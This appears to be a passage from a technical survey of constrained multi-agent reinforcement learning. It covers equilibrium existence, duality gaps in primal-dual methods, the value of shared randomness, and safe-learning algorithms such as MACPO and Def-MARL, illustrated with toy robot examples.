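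Allowing mixtures of outcomes may not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Boufous and colleagues state that one exists whenever the feasible probability distributions form a closed, convex set. Their proof follows Nash's and needs a certain mapping to be continuous, but they do not show that it is, and the set of permitted deviations can change abruptly when the policy changes slightly. It seems safer to treat the general claim as unsettled and to look for an equilibrium in the specific game being studied.

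Abrupt changes are also the main obstacle to proving that a generalised Nash equilibrium exists. The classical theorem, which Facchinei and Kanzow trace to Arrow and Debreu, requires each agent's permitted set to be convex and nonempty, and to change continuously with the others' choices.

Suppose Robot 1 carries glass again and is now allowed no near misses. It wants to go fast as often as that limit allows, while Robot 2 has no limit and wants to match Robot 1's speed. If Robot 2 always goes slow, Robot 1 always goes fast, so Robot 2 would rather go fast. If Robot 2 goes fast even once in a million trips, Robot 1 has to go slow on every trip, so Robot 2 would rather go slow. There is therefore no pair of policies that is an equilibrium.

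Allowing Robot 1 a near miss on 1% of trips restores an equilibrium, in which Robot 1 goes fast half the time and Robot 2 goes fast on 2% of trips. Robot 1 is then exactly at its limit, and Robot 2 matches Robot 1's choice half the time whatever it does.

The *Slater condition* provides this kind of tolerance. For a single decision-maker, it requires some policy that meets every limit with room to spare. Altman and Shwartz's existence theorem, for games with finitely many states and actions, uses the stronger version mentioned earlier: for any policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, each agent $i$ must have some policy $\pi_i$ with

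$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}[\text{cost } j] < d_j \quad \text{for each of its constraints } j.$$

With the 1% tolerance, Robot 1 satisfies this by always going slow, but if the tolerance is zero, going slow meets the limit exactly, with no slack.

Weaker results hold without the extra room. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, study games whose states can form a continuum, such as positions and speeds. These games may have no exact equilibrium in which each agent's policy depends only on the current state. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that approximate ones exist if each agent can always meet its limits, even with no room to spare. In an approximate equilibrium, costs may exceed the limits by up to $\varepsilon$, any small positive amount the designer chooses, and no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$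 by a permitted change. In the glass example with zero tolerance, the pair with 2% fast trips is such an equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Because the limits can be slightly exceeded, the result is more useful for battery drain or delays than for a rule that must never fail.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also prove that a *weak correlated equilibrium* exists when the slack never shrinks towards zero. In this equilibrium, each agent decides whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and an agent that accepts can't change its mind afterwards. This is a good model of software that commits to a central scheduler, but a poor model of drivers, who can see the traffic light before they decide.

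Even when an equilibrium exists, finding a good one can take a lot of computation. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023) proves a negative result for the general problem of finding the best approximate constrained equilibrium. But if the number of constraints is fixed, the paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means a fixed power of the problem's size bounds its running time.

### Budgets that must hold at every moment

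McMahan (2025), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, studies Markov games in which each agent has a budget that it may never exceed. If $c_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s cost at step $t$ and $B_i$ its budget, a feasible joint policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_{i,t} \le B_i \ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and every step } h\Big) = 1.$$

An *anytime-constrained equilibrium* is a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy without breaking any budget. Policies may depend on the full history so far, and the agents may use a shared signal. Private randomization doesn't help a deviating agent, because a deviation isn't allowed any chance of breaking a budget.

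McMahan's existence theorem shows that if the costs can take only finitely many values, an equilibrium exists whenever a feasible policy exists, with no Slater condition required. The equilibrium can even be *subgame-perfect*, which means the agents still play an equilibrium after any sequence of events that a feasible policy could produce.

McMahan also states the result for independent policies, but it fails in that case. Suppose two agents each pick a number from 1 to 3, where 1 follows 3, and Agent 2's number must be either the same as Agent 1's or the next one. Agent 1 wants the numbers to be equal and Agent 2 wants them to differ. Whenever they are equal, Agent 2 gains by switching to the next number, and Agent 1 then gains by matching it. If both randomise independently, some forbidden pair has a positive probability. If only one randomises, it would do better by always picking one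 of its two numbers. Feasible independent policies therefore exist, but none is an equilibrium. A signal that recommends each of the six permitted pairs equally often does produce an equilibrium, because any agent that disobeys it risks a forbidden pair.

#### Why finding a feasible policy is hard

The theorem does not establish whether a feasible policy exists. McMahan proves that deciding this is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every case unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with one state, two joint actions and fixed whole-number costs. The proof relies on a single-agent result from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and adds a player whose actions have no effect, so the difficulty comes from the budgets, not from conflict between the agents.

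Even such a small game can be hard to solve. Suppose a dispatcher assigns a list of parcels to two robots, one parcel per step. Carrying a parcel uses battery charge equal to its weight, and each robot starts with charge equal to half the total weight. The dispatcher has only two choices at each step, but the robots can carry every parcel only if the parcels can be split into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

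#### The feasibility tree

McMahan's algorithm tracks how much of each budget the agents have used and builds a tree of everything that could happen. At an OR node the agents choose a joint action, so one good option is enough. At an AND node chance determines the costs and the next state, so every possible outcome has to be good. The algorithm excludes any action that could immediately exceed a budget. It then marks branches that reach the last step as true and dead ends as false, and works backwards through the tree.

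Suppose Robot 1 has 3 units of charge, Robot 2 has 2, and they have two parcels to deliver. To deliver the first parcel, Robot 1 would need 2 units. Robot 2 would need 1 unit if the route is clear and 2 if there is a detour. To deliver the second parcel, Robot 1 would need 4 units and Robot 2 would need 1.

| First parcel | Charge used so far (Robot 1, Robot 2) | Second parcel | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
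| Robot 1 carries it | (2, 0) | Robot 2 can carry it | true |
| Robot 2 carries it, clear route | (0, 1) | Robot 2 can carry it | true |
| Robot 2 carries it, detour | (0, 2) | neither robot can carry it | false |

Giving the first parcel to Robot 2 has two possible outcomes. Neither exceeds its budget at that point, but one is a dead end, so the AND node for this choice is false. The starting point is an OR node and remains true because Robot 1 can carry the first parcel.

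After removing the false branches, the algorithm solves a game at each remaining node, from the last step back to the first. A linear program searches for an equilibrium that gives positive probability only to permitted joint actions, treating any forbidden deviation as infinitely bad. The agents need a shared signal because the permitted joint actions may be, for example, "Robot 1 takes the parcel and Robot 2 leaves it" and the reverse. If the robots randomised independently, they would sometimes both take it or both leave it.

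This equilibrium still depends on enforcement. McMahan motivates the definition by noting that infeasible policies are disastrous for an agent, which gives an agent good reason to protect its own budget. But the definition also forbids changes that break another agent's budget. Robot 1 might prefer to save its charge and refuse the first parcel, which could strand Robot 2. If the robots belong to different companies, Robot 1's owner may not mind.

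#### Approximate budgets

The size of the tree depends on how many different cost totals the agents can accumulate. Over 20 steps with whole-number costs from 0 to 10, each agent has 201 possible totals, so two agents have about 40,000 possible pairs. Measuring costs to a thousandth of a unit raises this to about 40 billion. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time when costs need few digits and the number of agents is fixed.

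For other cases, McMahan rounds each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Rounding removes less than $\varepsilon/H$ per step, so no agent exceeds its budget by more than $\varepsilon$. In the example, allowing an overshoot of 2 units means rounding to tenths, which reduces 40 billion pairs to about 4 million. Rounding down never rules out a feasible policy, so if one exists, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by a change that meets the true budgets. For a fixed number of agents, the running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ as long as no single cost is vastly larger than the budget, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents, even the whole-number version has more than 300 billion combinations of totals.

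An operator who can't accept any overshoot can reduce each budget by $\varepsilon$ before running the algorithm. The resulting policy respects the original budgets, but the algorithm may miss a feasible policy that uses the last bit of charge and report that none exists.

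## Computing a solution by pricing the constraints

McMahan's algorithm works through everything that could happen, which soon takes too much computation when there are many agents. A very common approach that needs less computation is to replace each limit with a penalty for breaking it. A fixed penalty per near miss doesn't work in the corridor, but the *primal-dual method* adjusts the penalty as it runs. This method is popular because each round is an ordinary problem without constraints, which standard learning software can handle. It finds the best feasible policy for a single agent but can fail for several agents that randomise independently.

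### Raising and lowering the price

Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy, $C(\pi)$ for its expected cost and $d$ for the limit. With a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the policy's priced score is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

A policy that exceeds the limit pays for the excess, and one that stays below it gets a refund. The method then repeats four steps:

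1. Start with a price of zero.
2. Find the policy with the highest score at the current price.
3. Measure that policy's cost.
4. Change the price to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a single dispatcher sets the speeds of both corridor robots, and the step size is 0.6. At a price of zero, the dispatcher sends both robots fast. This causes one near miss per trip, which is 1/2 too many, so the price rises by 0.3. The same happens at prices of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At 1.2, sending both slow scores better and causes no near misses, so the price falls back to 0.9. The price then keeps alternating between 0.9 and 1.2, and the dispatcher between "both fast" and "both slow".

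The solution is the average of these two policies, neither of which is the solution on its own. A dispatcher who tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them gets the same result as with the lamp, a return of 3.5 while staying exactly at the limit.

### Why it is exact for one agent

A feasible policy's priced score is its return plus a nonnegative term for any slack in the constraints. The highest priced score at any given price is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best feasible return.

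Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Their proof describes a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

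Returns and costs are weighted sums of these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. If one policy earns 3 at a cost of 0 and another earns 4 at a cost of 1, that third policy earns 3.5 at a cost of 1/2.

This means the curve showing the best return for each limit never sags below a straight line between two of its points. A price is the slope of a straight line resting on the curve from above, and because the curve doesn't sag, such a line can touch it at any limit.

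The result also nearly holds for neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$, the resulting loss is proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Paternain and colleagues also assume that training gets close to the best score at every price, which is hard to guarantee for a large network.

In a test of the method, an agent could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a planner found the best route at every price, the gap nearly disappeared. The gap shrank more slowly when the agent took only one learning step per price. The agent could not learn a successful route when its policy had to treat each very large block of the map as a single place.

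### Why it can fail for several agents

If the corridor robots choose their speeds independently, their priced score is

$$3 - p - q + 3pq - \lambda\left(pq - \tfrac12\right).$$

As with any fixed penalty, either "both slow" or "both fast" scores highest, so the highest score is

$$D(\lambda) = \max(3,\ 4-\lambda) + \frac{\lambda}{2} = \begin{cases} 4 - \lambda/2 & \text{if } \lambda \le 1,\\ 3 + \lambda/2 & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

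The dual function has a minimum of 3.5, at a price of 1. The best feasible independent policies achieve 3.09, so the gap is 0.41. "Both slow" and "both fast" tie at that price, although "both fast" breaks the limit.

For independent robots, the curve of best returns dips below the straight line from 3 to 4 that the dispatcher can reach by flipping a coin.

With a step size of 0.6, the robots would go through the same rounds as the dispatcher, since they can both go fast or both go slow without a signal. A problem arises when training stops and the robots have to settle on a policy.

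| What the robots do after training | Return | Near misses per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy found at a price of 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Keep the policy found at a price of 1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Each goes fast on a random half of its trips | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Both follow one shared coin | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging each robot's behaviour separately is worse than always going slow. Only the shared coin reproduces the average that the method has computed.

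In these rounds, the robots are assumed to find the best joint policy at every price. If each robot instead looks only for improvements it can make alone, both keep going fast until the price passes 2. Once both go slow, neither gains by speeding up alone at any price, so they stay slow even as the price falls back to zero. They meet the limit but earn only 3.

The changing price can also serve as the shared signal. In the Lagrangian method that Das, Paternain and colleagues published in 2025, the agents solve the game at the current prices, play it for a fixed period, update the prices from the costs they incurred, and repeat. The sequence of solutions is a Nash solution of the constrained game, with policies that change over time. In the corridor, both robots would watch the same price, going fast when it is 0.9 and slow when it is 1.2, and would average 3.5. But they would have to keep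 their price updates synchronized for as long as they operate, and the limit would hold only as an average over many periods.

### The value of a shared signal

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify the condition that causes the gap in teams. Let $\nu(a,b)$ be how often, in a given state, Agent 1 takes action $a$ while Agent 2 takes action $b$. If the agents randomise independently, these frequencies must satisfy

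$$\nu(a,b)\sum_{a',b'}\nu(a',b') = \Big(\sum_{b'}\nu(a,b')\Big)\Big(\sum_{a'}\nu(a',b)\Big).$$

With the shared coin, each corridor robot goes fast half the time. If they chose independently, both would go fast on a quarter of trips, but they both go fast on half. "Both slow" and "both fast" each satisfy the independence condition, but their average does not, so the set of achievable frequencies isn't convex.

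The difficulty arises only when a team has constraints. One agent with constraints can find its best policy with a linear program. A team without constraints always has a best policy in which no agent randomises, and standard planning methods can find it. For a team with constraints, Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm.

Their proof also shows that the gap is the return the team loses by not having a shared signal. At a fixed price no constraint remains, so one of the best policies is deterministic, and agents can follow it without a signal. The maximum priced score is therefore the same with or without a signal, and so is the lowest upper bound. A team with a signal can act as a single agent, for which the gap is zero, so this bound equals the best return with a signal. In the corridor, the team loses 0.41 per trip without the lamp.

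The bound is useful even when the method gives no usable policy. If two robots have found feasible independent policies worth 3.07, the bound of 3.5 means that no other policies can improve on them by more than 0.43.

Chen and colleagues' example of a gap can be pictured as two robots that meet at one of two docks to hand over parcels. They earn 1 if they choose the same dock and nothing otherwise, and they must meet at each dock in at least 1/16 of rounds. The discount factor is 1/2, so earning 1 in every round is worth 2 in total. With a shared signal, the robots always meet and earn 2. Without one, the best they can do is for each to choose the first dock a quarter of the time, or for each to choose it three quarters of the time. Either way, they meet at one dock in 1/16 of rounds and at the other in 9/16, for a total of 5/4, so the gap is 3/4.

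The robots can't learn this solution by pricing the constraints. In a simulation, the method alternated between always sending both robots to the first dock and always sending both to the second, and each policy neglects one dock. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy the method produces in this example breaks a constraint, even when it solves each step exactly.

The paper also gives a general bound. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, any shortfall in return shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the total violation, with each violation multiplied by the highest price the algorithm allows, may stay as high as twice the duality gap. That limit seems too low. In the dock example, the highest price is about 14.7 and the robots always fall short at one dock by 1/8, so the weighted violation stays at 1.83, while twice the gap is 1.5. The example still proves that longer training need not remove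 the violations.

### Switching between reward and safety

Chen and colleagues also propose a method without prices. In each round, the agents check the constraints in random order. If they find a violation larger than a set tolerance, every agent adjusts its policy to reduce it. Otherwise, every agent adjusts its policy to raise the reward.

This avoids the duality gap but introduces another error. The error depends on how much the effect of a joint change differs from the sum of the effects of each agent changing alone, and it disappears when the two are equal. In the corridor the difference is large. Starting from "both slow", either robot would lose 1 by going fast alone, so the separate effects add up to −2, but the robots would gain 1 by going fast together.

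In the dock example, the switching method gets close to the best independent policies from suitable starting points. But Chen and colleagues also give an example in which it fails and pricing works. Suppose the robots may use either dock but must meet in at least 90% of rounds. Pricing solves this in one round by sending both robots to the same dock every time. The switching method can fail if the robots' probabilities of choosing the first dock add up to 1, for example 0.7 and 0.3. Each robot shifts towards the dock the other prefers, but the probabilities still add up to 1, so the robots never meet in more than half of the rounds.

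This failure requires exact calculations, and random errors in the estimates would probably push the robots off that path. But they start on it if both initially choose each dock half the time, which is a natural default.

### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues use pricing only for single-agent problems, where it is exact. Their algorithm applies to *Markov potential games*, in which one function $\Phi$ records every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ alone changes its policy, and this turns the joint policy $\pi$ into $\pi'$, the agent's own return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

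$$R_i(\pi') - R_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi).$$

The simplest potential game is a team with one shared reward, where $\Phi$ is the team's return. Agents with different rewards can also form a potential game, as in some models of road congestion.

The agents start from a feasible joint policy. Each in turn computes the best policy it could switch to while the others keep theirs and the shared limit still holds. The agent with the largest gain then switches, and the process repeats until no agent can gain more than a small amount. Every switch raises $\Phi$, so the agents cannot return to an earlier joint policy. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, they reach an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$ after at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds.

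The equilibrium they reach depends on where they start, because a corridor robot gains by speeding up only if its partner goes fast on more than a third of trips. The following results assume that Robot 1 moves first when the gains are equal.

| Starting probabilities of going fast | Final probabilities | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.83 and 0.6 | 3.07 |
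| 0.707 and 0.707 | unchanged | 3.09 |

All of these end points meet the limit, but only the last is the best feasible team policy. An operator can try several starting points and keep the best result.

Finding a feasible starting policy is easy with one constraint, because the agents can ignore the reward and minimise the cost as a team, but it may be hard with several. The intermediate policies must also be feasible, since otherwise the algorithm can get stuck at a policy that violates a constraint and isn't an equilibrium.

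Alatur and colleagues also give bounds on how much data the agents need if they don't know how their actions change the state. With a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples grows roughly as

$$\frac{H^8}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the room to spare that each agent can secure whatever the others do. If the agents have to learn by acting in the real environment and stay within the limit as they explore, the bound becomes $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$, where $c$ is the margin by which each agent always has a safe policy available. Halving $\varepsilon$ then takes 32 times as much data, compared with 8 times in the simulator. These are upper bounds, so the agents may need far less. Both cover only a single constraint, because the single-agent methods they rely on do.

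In one test, two agents crossed a small grid and were allowed to collide with probability 0.1. Taking turns led them to policies that collided with exactly that probability. Solving the priced problem directly could instead return a policy that collided on every run.

### Learning at the same time

Agents that take turns learning need a schedule, and each must hold its policy fixed while the others learn. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes both requirements. All agents learn at once, and each observes only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost.

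The difficulty is that neither the potential nor the constraint is convex. The algorithm therefore solves a series of easier problems, each close to the current joint policy $\pi^{(t)}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \Phi(\pi) - \frac{\|\pi-\pi^{(t)}\|^2}{2\kappa} \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) + \frac{\|\pi-\pi^{(t)}\|^2}{2\kappa} + \beta \le d.$$

The squared distance penalises large changes and, if $\kappa$ is small enough, makes each problem convex. It also tightens the constraint, so an exact solution stays below the limit by at least $\beta$. To solve each problem, every agent takes a step to improve its reward if the estimated cost is low enough, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the cost. Each agent can calculate its own steps without knowing $\Phi$ or the other agents' policies.

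With exact gradients, the algorithm takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps to find an approximate equilibrium. With sampled data, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples, so halving the error takes 128 times as much data. The algorithm is guaranteed to produce an approximate equilibrium at some step, but not necessarily at the last one.

The agents still coordinate to some extent, since they must all run the same algorithm and start from a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. The proof also assumes that at the end of each inner loop they make the same random choice of which policy to keep. This shared draw happens only during training, and the final policies remain independent. The method doesn't yet cover agents with different costs.

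Jordan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems in which competitors would be unlikely to take turns. In one, up to eight factories chose between clean and dirty production under a pollution tax, with a minimum on total output. In the other, small electricity producers decided how much to sell while the grid limited the expected total. In both cases the agents settled near an equilibrium that approximately met the constraint.

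### Papers that report no gap

Two papers claim strong duality (a gap of zero) for problems that seem to include the corridor. Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim it in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* for potential games in which each agent can always meet the shared limit with room to spare, whatever the others do. The corridor satisfies this condition, but its gap is 0.41.

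The two results differ in how the agents may randomise. Feng and colleagues define an equilibrium using independent policies, but their proof requires a convex set of distributions over joint behaviour. The set is convex if the agents can correlate their actions, but not otherwise. Their theorem therefore holds for robots with a lamp, and the corridor is a counterexample for robots without one.

Their algorithm also ends with a shared random choice. It picks one training round at random, and every agent uses its policy from that round. If the corridor robots find the best joint policy at each price, about half of the draws select "both fast". The average over many draws meets the limit, but a pair that draws "both fast" will have a near miss on every trip. Drawing again before each trip would fix this, but the robots would then need a shared signal while they operate.

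One part of their work, checking how much room to spare an agent can secure, does not depend on strong duality. They treat all the other agents as one opponent who tries to maximize the cost, and solve the resulting zero-sum game. In the corridor, each robot can secure 1/2.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) studies teams whose members each see only part of what is going on. It explicitly rules out shared randomness, so the explanation for Feng and colleagues' result doesn't apply. The proof lets each agent draw its policy separately from a mixture and wrongly treats the set of all such combined mixtures as convex. Averaging "always slow" and "always fast" for the whole team again requires a shared coin flip. If the robots make a single trip and nothing happens afterwards, the corridor example is a counterexample to the theorem.

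On a longer task, their policies can do better than those of Chen and colleagues, because they can depend on the time as well as on what an agent has seen. Two robots with synchronised clocks could both go fast on every second trip and earn 3.5 without tossing a coin. The clock then replaces the lamp, but this helps only if there are enough trips to alternate between.

Pricing does have guarantees for some games in which each player's actions affect only its own state. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies a zero-sum game of this kind, where a constraint limits the two players' combined expected use of a shared budget. Over $T$ episodes, both the total violation and the players' total regret, which measures how far they fall short of equilibrium play, grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.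 Playing four times as many episodes therefore halves the bound on the average violation per episode, although episodes that stay under the budget can offset episodes that exceed it.

A shared budget alone would not remove the gap in the corridor. Suppose the operator replaced the near-miss limit with a rule that, on average, at most one robot per trip may go fast, so that $p+q \le 1$. The robots' constraint costs would then add up, but the team would still do best by matching speeds. Choosing independently, the robots could do no better than always going slow, for a return of 3. With a shared coin they would earn 3.5, a gap of 0.5, which is larger than under the original limit.

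## Training larger teams under constraints

Ten robots with five speeds each have almost ten million joint actions at every step. Their positions can also take infinitely many values, so no table can hold a policy for such a team. Researchers instead represent each agent's policy as a neural network that maps observations to action probabilities, and improve it in small steps using simulated runs. The agents usually share information during training and act separately afterwards.

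### Updating one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two methods that later work commonly uses for comparison. In both methods, all agents share one reward, each has its own cost limits, and they update their policies one after another in random order.

When its turn comes, an agent estimates how much each of its actions would add to the return, given that earlier agents already use their new policies and later ones still use their old ones. Let $A$ be the gain from a joint action in state $s$ compared with the current joint policy. It splits exactly into one term per agent:

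$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(s,\,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},\,a_i).$$

If each agent makes its own term positive on average, the total is positive too. But an agent cannot see the terms that come after its own. Suppose both corridor robots go slow, and Robot 1 moves first. Switching both to fast would gain 1 in total, with −1 for Robot 1 and +2 for Robot 2. Robot 1 sees only the loss, so it stays slow.

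Each agent also has to keep its estimated cost within its limits. If the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, agent $i$'s cost satisfies

$$C_i(\pi') \;\le\; C_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi'_i) + \nu\sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi_h,\pi'_h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A^{C}_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the change in cost that the agent predicts from its own new policy, $A^C_i$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the average, and $D$ measures how far a policy has moved in the state where it changed most. The last term covers everything the prediction leaves out, including the effects of other agents' policy changes. If every step keeps the right-hand side within the limit, the return never falls and every policy during training satisfies the constraints.

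This works only with extremely small steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum extra cost of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If an agent is 0.1 below its cost limit and chooses between two actions with equal probability, it may shift those probabilities by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if no other agent changes its policy.

The guarantee also assumes that the agents know the exact effects of their actions and start within their limits. An agent's immediate cost can depend only on the state and its own action. A near miss in the corridor depends on both robots' actions, so the guarantee covers it only if the model records it in the next state and assigns its cost there.

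The practical version of MACPO uses the average policy change over sampled states instead of the largest change, and replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations. If a step breaks a limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. *SafeDiSTL* points out that a trained network may still break the constraints because of sampling errors and these approximations. In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues add that MACPO's updates often become infeasible and that its recovery steps can waste samples. Their method first finds the best update without regard to what the network can represent, then trains the network to imitate it.

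MAPPO-Lagrangian is a simpler method that adds a penalty for each constraint, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. It limits the size of each policy update by ignoring any benefit from changing an action's probability beyond a set range.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots. Different agents controlled different parts of each robot's body and had to move it without touching unsafe areas. Over five training runs per task, both methods started from unsafe policies and quickly reduced the safety cost to almost zero. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, which ignores safety, on any task.

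### Staying where safety can last

Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second, and each can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. Each needs 2 metres to stop, so if they are 3 metres apart, they can no longer avoid a collision. Under a limit on average cost, the robots incur no cost until they collide, and runs that end in a collision are allowed if they are rare enough.

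Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require the constraint to hold in every state the agents visit. Their method therefore has to find the states from which the team can stay safe for ever, which control theorists call a *controlled invariant set*. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, negative if the state is unsafe. For a joint policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1, the safety value is

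$$V_h^{\pi}(x) = \inf_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The safety value is zero or more exactly when every state on the path from $x$ is safe. In the example, a gap of 3 metres has a positive margin but a negative safety value.

Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy is trained only to raise the safety value. Its task policy maximises reward using only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. In states where the safety policies fail, the task policy copies the safety policy.

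The agents take turns improving both policies. With six agents and ten actions each, this means comparing 60 actions per state instead of a million. An agent's permitted actions depend on what the others do. Each update must keep the current joint action safe, so the next agent always has at least one safe option, which is to leave its own action unchanged.

Li and Azizan prove that the procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, assuming finitely many states and actions, one shared reward and exact calculations. But the safe region the agents find may be too small. Suppose two robots can pass each other only if both move to the right, and the margin records only whether they touch. If one moves over alone, they still touch, so neither can improve the safety value by itself. If both start by driving straight ahead, the method may treat the situation as unavoidably unsafe even though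 a safe joint policy exists.

For continuous problems, Li and Azizan replace the tables with neural networks. The agents can no longer list their safe actions, so the method penalizes them for leaving the estimated safe region and loses its guarantee. In tests on simulated running robots, this version earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with no more violations. Two methods that ignored safety earned still more, but violated the constraints heavily.

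### Searching over a reward target

The *epigraph form*, a standard technique in optimisation, avoids prices by turning the constrained problem into a search for the highest reward target that the team can reach safely. If $R(\pi)$ is the return and $m(\pi)$ the safety margin, the problem becomes

$$\max_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_\pi\ \min\big\{\,m(\pi),\ R(\pi)-z\,\big\} \ge 0.$$

For a given target $z$, the agents try to maximize the smaller of the safety margin and the amount by which they beat the target. If both can be at least zero, the target is achievable and $z$ can go up. Extra reward can't make up for a negative safety margin, because only the smaller number counts.

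In the corridor, the margin is $1/2 - pq$. The best score for each target is as follows:

| Reward target $z$ | Each robot's best probability of going fast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.683 | 0.033 |
| 3.05 | 0.697 | 0.014 |
| 3.086 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 3.20 | 0.737 | −0.044 |

The search stops at the best feasible independent policies, which no penalty weight can select because of the duality gap. But the agents still have to solve the problem for each target, which can be hard. With a target of 3.05, two robots that always go slow score −0.05. If either one sped up slightly, the score would fall, so a method that makes only small improvements would get stuck.

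*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to teams that must never break a constraint. Its method, Def-MARL, addresses a problem with Lagrange multipliers, the weights on the penalties for violations, when the limit on violations is zero. A multiplier normally falls when violations are below the limit, but violations can never be below zero. The multiplier can therefore only rise, which makes the updates increasingly large and destabilises training.

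Def-MARL trains the networks on many random targets, with the target as an extra input. In operation, each agent finds the most ambitious target that it estimates to be safe for itself. In theory, the team then adopts the least ambitious of these, but in the experiments each agent used its own. Exchanging targets changed the safety rates by only about one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues measured safety as the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole run. In six simulated tasks with three agents, this share was between 97.9% and 99.0%. At 97.9%, only 2.1% of agents broke a constraint, but the share of runs with a violation could be anywhere from 2.1%, if all three agents failed together, to 6.3%, if they failed in different runs.

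Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and then used it for 512. It kept 99.5% of them safe, so two or three agents broke a constraint in an average run. In one task, a larger safety margin raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100%, but it also raised the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

Def-MARL also flew small quadcopters. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals without deciding in advance which drone would go where. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. A central planner that repeatedly optimised the next few moves never succeeded, because it sent only the nearest drone through. With a goal assigned to each drone, it succeeded in 87.5% of runs, and separate planners on each drone succeeded in 62.5%. Def-MARL also had no violations in 16 runs of a task in which two drones kept a third in view. However, 16 runs without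 a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The method does not model noise or communication delays, and its safety guarantee requires perfectly trained networks.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use the epigraph form to constrain task performance rather than safety. Their agents try to reach unfamiliar situations without letting the team's performance fall below its previous level. Each agent has an exploration target, which the method raises when a run explores more and still beats the recent performance level. Because the constraint protects reward, their tests compare task returns rather than violation rates. They name safety constraints as future work.

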